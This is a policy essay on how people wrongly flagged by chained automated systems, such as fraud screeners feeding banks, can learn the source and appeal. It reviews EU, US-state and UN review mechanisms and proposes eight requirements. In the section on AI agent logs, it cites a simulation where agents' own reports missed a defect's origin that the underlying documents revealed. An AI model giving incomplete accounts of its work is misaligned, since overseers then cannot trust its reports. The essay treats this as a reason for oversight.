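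But the directive covers only part of a chain like the one in London. If the same thing happened in an EU city, Uber would have to review its own decision within two weeks, but the directive wouldn't require the licensing authority to review the driver's license. It also wouldn't expressly require Uber to name the company that supplied the face-matching software. The driver could at least show Uber's written answer to the authority or a court. If Uber quickly admitted that the check was wrong, that might be enough to get the license back.

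EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. It isn't clear how many met the deadline. Luxembourg's government had introduced a bill in February, according to Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive*, but some countries were far behind. Eurofound (2026) reported that Germany hadn't published a draft by September 28, about nine weeks before the deadline. The upper house of its parliament had asked the government for a bill three days earlier. Hungary had taken no steps when CMS's *From gig to guarantee* was written.

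Delays in passing national laws matter because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes its law, a driver there would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2026) warned that poorly designed national laws could leave workers with "empty rights on paper". For example, a company could meet the two-week deadline with a standard letter from an employee who had seen only the software's result.

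### Sellers could lose a useful notice

A separate EU regulation protects businesses that sell through online platforms. If a marketplace suspends a seller, it must normally explain the specific facts behind the decision, including the contents of any third-party complaint. Suppose a brand-protection company's software wrongly flags a woman's handmade bags as counterfeit and reports her to a marketplace. She might not learn the company's name, but she would learn what it had alleged and could send the marketplace proof that she made the bags.

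The marketplace must usually give her 30 days' notice before closing her account completely. Larger platforms must also have a complaints system and name mediators who can help settle disputes. A mediator can't order the brand-protection company to correct its records, so she might have to start again if the company reported her to another marketplace.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would repeal most of this regulation but temporarily keep some provisions that other EU laws refer to, including those on suspensions and complaints. The Commission considers the regulation largely redundant because of newer platform laws. That argument is fair when a marketplace removes a listing for breaking its rules, because the DSA also requires the marketplace to give reasons.

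The DSA and the platform-to-business regulation overlap less when an outside firm flags the seller rather than her listings. If a marketplace closes her account because a screening firm rates her as a fraud risk, the marketplace might argue that the DSA doesn't apply. The platform-to-business regulation covers the closure regardless of the reason, though it has exceptions to the duty to explain. Repealing it would therefore be most likely to hurt sellers in decision chains. The repeal isn't law yet, so sellers still have these rights.

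### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation already apply?

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists many of the systems that the Act subjects to special rules as high-risk, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed system can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organization that used the system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

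In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for the systems in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. On that reading, the right already applies.

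They may not be able to use it yet, because of another provision in the same amendment. Article 111(2) exempts the operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the relevant Chapter III rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that. Deployers count as operators, as Taylor Wessing points out. For hiring systems, those rules apply from December 2, 2027, so read literally, the exemption covers every hiring system in use today. A company could add that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply yet either.

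There are good arguments against reading the exemption so broadly. The amendment's preamble describes the exemption as a way to keep selling an existing design without new requirements or certification, and a company can explain a decision without redesigning anything. Lawmakers also left Article 86's starting date unchanged, which would be odd if nobody could use the right for its first 16 months. But the exemption refers to the whole regulation and makes an exception only for the Act's prohibited practices. So although Article 86 has formally applied since August, a company that refuses to explain a decision before December 2027 would have a serious defense.

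Under Article 26(11), deployers that use a listed system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell them so. That duty is in Chapter III, so it doesn't start until December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant may not know that there is an AI system to ask about.

### Explanation without an appeal

Even when Article 86 fully applies, Ruth's bank will probably owe her no explanation under the Act. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud.

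Suppose the firm had instead sold the bank a low credit score, and an employee had weighed it with other evidence before refusing Ruth a loan. Article 86 could then be useful, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not apply. But the explanation would come from the bank, which might know only the score. The consumer organization BEUC (2026) thinks the explanation should include the specific data used. If courts agree and the bank can get the data from the firm, Ruth might discover that it describes another woman. Otherwise, she might not know whom to ask, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* contains no duty to name the system's provider in the notice.

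An explanation also doesn't entitle her to a new decision. The Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether companies comply, but a complaint isn't an appeal against the refused loan. Some people may not know where to complain. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed countries' progress in 2026, only five had notified the Commission of a contact point for these authorities, and three more were waiting for a final national decision.

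The Act does more to get companies to share information with each other. If a bank changes the purpose of a general scoring tool so that it becomes a high-risk system, Article 25 treats the bank as the system's new provider. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and give the bank access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out these duties and added fines for violating them. If the bank knew, for example, that the tool often confused people with the same name, it could require a date of birth before acting on a match.

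But the original provider can avoid those duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. World-Check's disclaimers similarly told banks to verify its profiles before acting. Such a warning may be reasonable, since a company can't prepare every product for every use, but it is less convincing if the company knows customers routinely ignore it.

Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This could extend the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described, because a provider would know more about the components it uses. But Ruth would have no right to see the agreement or to make either company use it to investigate her case.

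### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required a company that made an adverse decision with a high-risk system to disclose the sources of the data, let the person correct mistakes and, where technically feasible, let them appeal to a human. Someone like Ruth could have used that disclosure to find the screening firm.

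Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the original requirement for companies to assess their systems' impact. Companies will still have to inform people and keep records, and people will have rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. Proskauer advises employers to prepare notices and review processes for hiring, promotion and pay decisions.

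The phrase "materially influence" could matter a great deal in a decision chain because it would probably cover closures that bank employees routinely approve on the software's recommendation.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules with a narrower test in 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. They don't apply if a person who understands the software's output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every flag without looking at anything else wouldn't exempt the business.

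When the California rules do apply, a business must notify people before it uses the technology. People can ask how it reached a decision about them and can often opt out. A business can instead let them appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. That reviewer works for the enforcer, so Ruth's appeal could reopen an account without correcting the firm's record.

The rules count decisions about bank accounts as significant, but Ruth's bank might not have to follow them. California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the main federal law on financial privacy, and that law covers much of what banks know about their customers. An online shop, however, might have to offer Ruth an appeal if it refused to let her pay in installments because of the same flag that led the bank to close her account.

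## What oversight should be required of chained AI systems?

Existing laws each give Ruth part of what she needs, such as a notice naming the source or a duty to pass on corrections, but none combines these duties for every kind of flag. The table lists eight requirements that together would cover most of the failures in Ruth's appeal. Some extend existing rules or published proposals, and others are inferences from the cases in earlier sections.

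| Requirement | Failure it answers | Closest precedent | Main cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice naming the source | Ruth doesn't know the firm exists | US credit-reporting law | May alert real fraudsters | Existing law, extended to all flags |
| Record of origin, confidence and expiry | A suspicion turns into a finding | EU limit on keeping copied insolvency records | New software and more stored data | Inference, except for logs, which Stewart proposes |
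| Duty to open the appeal wherever she complains | Each organization points to the other | GDPR rule for joint controllers | Staff time | Inference |
| Reviewer with power over the flag | Her bank can't correct it | The later hearing in *Mathews* | Trained reviewers with access to evidence | Inference from court rulings |
| Interim relief scaled to harm | The lockout starts before the review ends | *Goldberg*'s hearing before payments stop | Some fraudsters keep limited access | Inference |
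| Corrections to all recipients, with confirmation | Other banks keep the flag | GDPR Article 19 and the order in *Ibrahim* | Tracking every recipient | Existing law, with confirmation added |
| Joint liability, divided later | Nobody pays for her losses | GDPR Article 82 | Flags become more expensive | Existing law, extended |
| Audits of the whole chain | Nobody counts wrongful lockouts | The National Audit Office's report on HMRC | Access to several organizations' records | Inference; Stewart proposes tests of single systems |

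Ruth would need to be able to enforce these requirements herself. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and distinguished an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never received the notice could do little about it. A 2024 federal memorandum required notice, human review and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept appeals but dropped the notice, so people may not know there is anything to appeal.

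### What should travel with a flag?

The bank's letter to Ruth should name the screening firm, describe the flag, and give the flag's date and reference number. The number matters because a person can have several flags. Mr I, for example, failed to prove that Lloyds had cost him a job because his evidence referred to a different one.

The flag itself should also carry a record that the bank's staff and software can read. For Ruth, it might look like this.

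| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Match made by the firm's software with a purchased fraud record |
| Basis | First and last name only; date of birth not compared |
| Confidence | About 31 of every 100 such flags are correct |
| Intended use | Check the customer's identity before taking any action |
| Expiry | 90 days, unless the firm checks the match again |
| Recipients | Three banks, with the date each received it |

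The 31% comes from the invented example, in which the firm flagged 900 fraudsters and 1,998 honest people. A bank employee who saw that figure would have good reason to ask Ruth for her date of birth. But the firm could estimate the figure only if banks reported what they later learned about flagged customers. For a flag that a person filed, such as a Cifas marker, a plain statement would be better than a percentage, for example that the filer had reasonable suspicion but never asked the customer for an explanation.

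An expiry date would stop a flag from outlasting its evidence. Flags on some actual fraudsters would lapse too, so the firm would have to recheck serious cases before their flags expired.

A record won't make a bank act carefully. The Home Office warned HMRC that travel data alone didn't show where a parent lived, and World-Check told banks to verify its profiles. World-Check's warning would have more effect if banks that ignored it had to pay a larger share of any compensation.

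### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

If AI agents handle both ends of the chain, a flag could close Ruth's account within a second, without any employee at either company seeing her name. Each agent would need an identifier that other systems could check, and each organization would need a log of what its agents did, so that people could work out afterwards what happened.

The identifier should name both the agent and the company responsible for it, because an agent may exist for only a few seconds and Ruth can't complain to it once it has stopped running. The identifier should also specify the model version and the instructions the agent was following, because the company might change either before she appeals.

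The log should show what the agent received, what it did and where it sent the result. If both companies' logs included the flag's reference number, a reviewer could link them and trace the closure back to the name match. The agents' own summaries wouldn't be enough. In Arslan's simulation, where no agent had suspected the true origin of a defect, an auditor found it far more often from the underlying documents than from the agents' reports.

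Stewart proposes that organizations keep logs for three years. If an organization didn't keep the version of the model that made a decision, a reviewer would presume in the affected person's favor. This presumption gives companies a strong reason to keep records, but keeping logs that long also means storing accusations against innocent people. The logs should therefore be available for appeals and audits but not for screening new customers.

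### Who should hear the appeal?

Ruth should be able to complain to either the firm or any of her banks. The one she chose would give her a case number and forward her evidence to the others within, for example, two working days. Any deadline would run from her first complaint. This answers Balayn and colleagues' question about who has to respond, at least for the start of an appeal.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems and found six kinds of response from the organizations involved, including denying responsibility, restricting people's ability to object, and making concessions to gain time. The study doesn't show how common each response is, because its cases were chosen for being well documented. Under this duty, an organization that denied responsibility would still have to forward the complaint, and the deadline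 would keep running.

The duty would also save time, because the organizations wouldn't have to wait for one another as they do in a Cifas dispute. If the firm and the bank had to investigate at the same time and finish within 30 days, Ruth would have an answer halfway through her 60 days' notice.

The person who decides the appeal needs access to the fraud record and the authority to withdraw the flag. In a simple case of mistaken identity, the reviewer could be an employee of the firm who had no part in the original match. An outside reviewer would be better if the firm stood by an accusation that Ruth denied, since the firm might lose customers by admitting that its flags were unreliable.

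Once the firm withdraws the flag, each bank should have to decide again as if the flag had never existed, and give Ruth any other reason it has for keeping the account closed.

### What happens while she waits?

Interim relief should depend on what the person stands to lose and what others would risk. A person banned from one shop can usually buy food elsewhere, but losing a bank account may leave someone unable to pay rent. Although the bank can't safely give a suspected fraudster full access, it could let Ruth receive wages and pay her landlord while blocking large transfers and payments to new recipients.

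In the invented example, about 2.2 honest people are flagged for every fraudster. Suppose a complete block costs each honest customer €900, the amount the closures cost Ruth, and limited access prevents all of that loss. Limited access would then do less harm overall if the average fraudster could steal less than about €2,000 through it. The bank can reduce that amount by lowering the transfer limit.

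That arithmetic works poorly when the possible harm is violence or child abuse. A platform might reasonably suspend a suspect's private messages while letting them download family photos and keep the email address they use for work. If no partial restriction is safe, the review should take days instead of weeks.

### Corrections and compensation

The United Nations quickly distributes changes to its list of people linked to Islamic State and Al-Qaida. After each update, it emails governments, regional organizations and private subscribers, and publishes a version that software can read, according to *October 26, 2026* (2026) on Mr. Sanctions, a blog that reprints sanctions notices. The UN amended three people's entries on October 26, and the United Kingdom changed its own list the next day, according to the blog's *October 27, 2026* (2026). If the UN can distribute changes to a list that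 governments and banks around the world use, a screening firm can probably send its changes to three banks.

Sending a correction doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. Each bank should confirm that it deleted the flag, and report whether it reopened the account and whether it had passed the flag on. The firm would give Ruth those answers and tell a regulator about any bank that didn't reply. It would also have to store the correction where next month's fraud data couldn't overwrite it. Pi and colleagues advise people who win a dispute to treat carrying out the result as a separate stage, and to keep pressing until it is done.

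Joint liability would extend the GDPR's rule on shared compensation to every kind of flag, even when the companies process data separately. After one company had paid Ruth, the firm might bear most of the cost because it matched names without dates of birth, and a bank that ignored the advice to check her identity would bear a share.

This would help most when the source is hard to reach. Pi and colleagues mention that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with GDPR fines and has no office or assets in the EU. Someone wrongly flagged by such a company could instead claim from the local business that acted on the flag. That business chose its supplier and could have required a guarantee.

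But joint liability could also reduce the number of suppliers. Banks would probably prefer large screening firms that could afford to repay them, so more banks might use the same software. Capping small suppliers' share of the liability or creating a common insurance fund could limit this effect, though either would reduce what a careless supplier pays for its mistakes.

### Auditing the whole chain

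Separate audits of the screening firm and the bank might find that the firm's software compared names correctly and that the bank's employees followed the rules, but neither audit would show how many honest people lost their accounts.

A better audit would take a random sample of flags and follow each one from the original record to the bank's decision and any later correction. In the invented example, 69% of flags are wrong. With a sample of 200, an auditor could usually estimate that figure to within about six percentage points without examining every customer. The auditor would need authority over both companies and a way to find out whether each sampled person was flagged correctly, which would be the main expense.

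The audit should also lead to corrections. Gaikwad and colleagues note that New York City's required bias audits established a procedure and left remedies to other mechanisms. If an auditor finds 138 wrong flags in a sample of 200, those 138 people should hear about it, and the firm should look for others with the same error.

### Stewart's right to test the system

People can't use a passport to disprove a low score based on accurate information, so Stewart proposes letting them test the software. They would have 30 days after a decision to request access to a copy of the version that made it. They could then change parts of their application and see whether the result changed, without seeing how the model works.

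In Stewart's example, hiring software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing only her name raises it from 0.42 to 0.58, which is still too low. The first result suggests that the software may penalize her age, and the employer would have to justify the difference in scores.

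Maria chooses which change to test, so she can test a factor that the employer would prefer not to discuss. With an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the organization providing it decides which change to describe.

Any of four results would give someone grounds for an appeal:

- The decision changes from rejection to acceptance, or the reverse.
- The person's ranking moves by more than 15 percentile points.
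- The ranking moves by more than 5 points when the person was already within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes produce a pattern consistent with known discrimination.

None of these would automatically reverse the decision. An employer may have a good reason for valuing recent experience, for example, and an adjudicator would have to judge that reason. Stewart estimates that a 10-point threshold would send about 40% of tests to review and a 20-point threshold about 8%, but these numbers are provisional because the estimate of ordinary variation in scores comes from informal testing.

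The proposal fits Ruth's case less well. If she changed her date of birth and the flag stayed, she would have strong evidence that the software ignored dates of birth. But all four criteria cover results that change too much, and hers doesn't change when it should. A fifth criterion could cover software that ignores a relevant fact.

A test of a decision chain would also have to cover both the firm's model and each bank's rule, by running the model and then applying each rule to the score. If a correction lowered Ruth's score from 87 to 82, she would still be above one bank's cut-off of 80 and below another's cut-off of 90. Stewart would require contracts to pass the testing duty on to outside suppliers, so a bank couldn't avoid it by buying the software from another company.

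People with little time or technical knowledge may find such tests difficult. Stewart suggests providing standard tests on request, reporting the results in plain language and offering publicly funded help. A representative who tested the same software for many clients could recognize a problem that each client alone might mistake for bad luck.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN sanctions list is the longest-running test of outside review for a shared list. A Security Council committee decides who is listed, and governments enforce its decisions by freezing assets and restricting travel, so a wrong entry can affect someone in almost every country. In 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal, according to the United Nations.

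The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, interviews the person or their lawyer, and sends a report with a recommendation to the committee, which makes the decision. Richard Malanjum (2024), then the Ombudsperson, explained in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the review considers whether the evidence supports a listing now and isn't bound by national courts' findings. He welcomed a 2024 change that lets applicants receive the report itself, with sensitive security information removed, instead of a summary.

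By March 28, 2025, the Security Council's ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee had decided, through the full procedure, 105 requests for removal from its sanctions list. It granted 72 (69%) and refused 33, according to Malanjum's *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (2025). The successful requests removed 67 people and 28 organizations. The committee removed another entry that June, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

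As with other appeals, the success rate isn't the error rate for the whole list. Someone who once supported Al-Qaida can also win by showing that they no longer do. The office had accepted only 112 requests by then, which Malanjum thought might be partly because listed people didn't know they could apply. If the notice doesn't mention the review, few people will benefit from it, even if requests often succeed.

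The office also has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, so the Ombudsperson can sometimes assess material that the applicant can't see. But governments don't have to answer, and in two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven didn't respond. A reviewer of private lists would need stronger powers. If a source fails to provide its evidence by the deadline, the flag should lapse everywhere.

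The five most recent decisions in Malanjum's letters took about 12 to 14 months, which would be far too slow for Ruth. An outside review should therefore come after a quick check by the source and apply mainly to disputed accusations.

Funding is another problem. In one case, the UN had no money for Malanjum to travel to interview an applicant on time, so the committee extended the deadline by two months. Translation delays held up other cases. The Ombudsperson works under a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval, and the Security Council has extended the office only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. A fee on companies that sell flags could fund a reviewer for private lists more reliably, as long as the companies had no say in appointing the reviewer.

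### How many more people would be cleared?

In the original example, only about 215 of the 1,998 wrongly flagged people cleared their names at all three banks. Suppose the requirements raised the chance of learning the source and the chance of finding a forum with power to 0.95 each, and the chance of a correction reaching each bank to 0.99. The chance of winning stays at 0.7. The share cleared everywhere would be

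0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.613

or about 61%, some 1,225 people. All of these inputs are assumed, and no study shows that the requirements would achieve them. With more modest improvements, to 0.8 for the source and the forum and 0.9 for corrections, about 653 people would be cleared.

| What improves | People cleared everywhere |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 215 |
| Corrections only, to 0.99 | 407 |
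| Source and forum only, to 0.95 each | 646 |
| All three | 1,225 |

Of the 773 people who would still not be cleared everywhere, about 541 would have reached the right forum and lost. Improving the chance of winning helped least in the original example, but after these changes it would help most. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 would clear about 175 more people, while telling every remaining person the source of the flag would clear about 64. Once people can easily find the right reviewer, the quality of the evidence matters more, so the record attached to the flag and the right to test the system become more valuable.

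### Would stronger appeals help criminals?

A notice that names the source could lead a money launderer to move funds before the police arrive. Anti-money-laundering laws often forbid banks to tell customers about such suspicions. Companies should therefore be able to delay the notice, but only if an outside official approves the delay and sets an end date. Otherwise a company could delay every notice by calling the flag part of an investigation. The eventual notice can leave out details that would expose an informant or a detection method, much as the EU visa rulings allow.

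The risk of warning a fraudster is much smaller once a bank has closed the account. The fraudster already knows that something has gone wrong and learns little from the name of a widely used screening firm, but that name could help an honest customer a great deal.

Stewart's testing right creates a more serious risk of gaming. Stewart would limit people to 50 tests per decision, too few to reconstruct a complicated model, but a criminal may need to find only one weakness. With ten yes-or-no tests, someone could find the exact dollar amount, among 1,024 possibilities, at which a transfer triggers an alert. For fraud detection, Stewart therefore proposes that a licensed representative run the tests instead of the client and report only what matters to the client's case, perhaps after a delay.

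The limits need more work. An appendix to Stewart's paper also proposes a cap of ten tests a month across all of a person's applications. Read literally, this cap would make someone wait five months to use their 50 tests, and even the standard set of 10 to 15 could take two months.

Companies could also cheat by making the test copy fairer than the software they use. Stewart compares this to cheating on car emissions tests and proposes surprise inspections and penalties. An inspector could submit the same applications to both the test system and the real one and compare the results.

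### Trade secrets, small firms and lost warnings

Most of the eight requirements don't involve trade secrets. Ruth doesn't need the firm's formula to learn who sent the flag, what data it was based on or who received it. Testing could reveal something valuable about the model, but the limits and the representative would reduce that risk. If a dispute depended on the formula, a court or outside reviewer could examine it privately.

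The cost of appeals would depend on how many people appealed and how carefully reviewers read their evidence. If fraudsters appealed at the same rate as honest customers, the firm in the example would have about 2,615 appeals for every million people it screened. At $100 per appeal, that would cost about $261,500, or 26 cents per person screened. Stewart estimates that handling a US credit-report dispute costs only $5 to $10, but that figure may reflect quick, automated checks.

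A small shop that subscribes to a watchlist could meet most of its duties by giving customers a standard notice and forwarding their complaints. A small company that creates flags would have a harder time, but it shouldn't be exempt, because a wrong flag from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company. It could share reviewers with other companies through a trade association.

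The hardest objection to answer is that companies would share fewer useful warnings. Malanjum raised a similar concern about publishing the Ombudsperson's reports, since governments might withhold information if they expected it to become public. A screening firm facing lawsuits might likewise withhold weak but correct suspicions.

Catching fewer fraudsters might still be worthwhile if the firm also flagged fewer honest people. Suppose it became more cautious and flagged 855 fraudsters instead of 900, but only 999 honest people instead of 1,998. It would miss 45 more fraudsters and spare 999 honest people, which would be an improvement unless missing one fraudster did more than 22 times as much harm as wrongly flagging one honest person. Missing a case of ordinary bank fraud often might not do that much harm, but missing a case of child abuse easily could. Rules for child abuse warnings should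 therefore protect companies that share an honest suspicion, label it as one and correct it promptly. The company that receives the warning would still have to investigate before treating it as proof.
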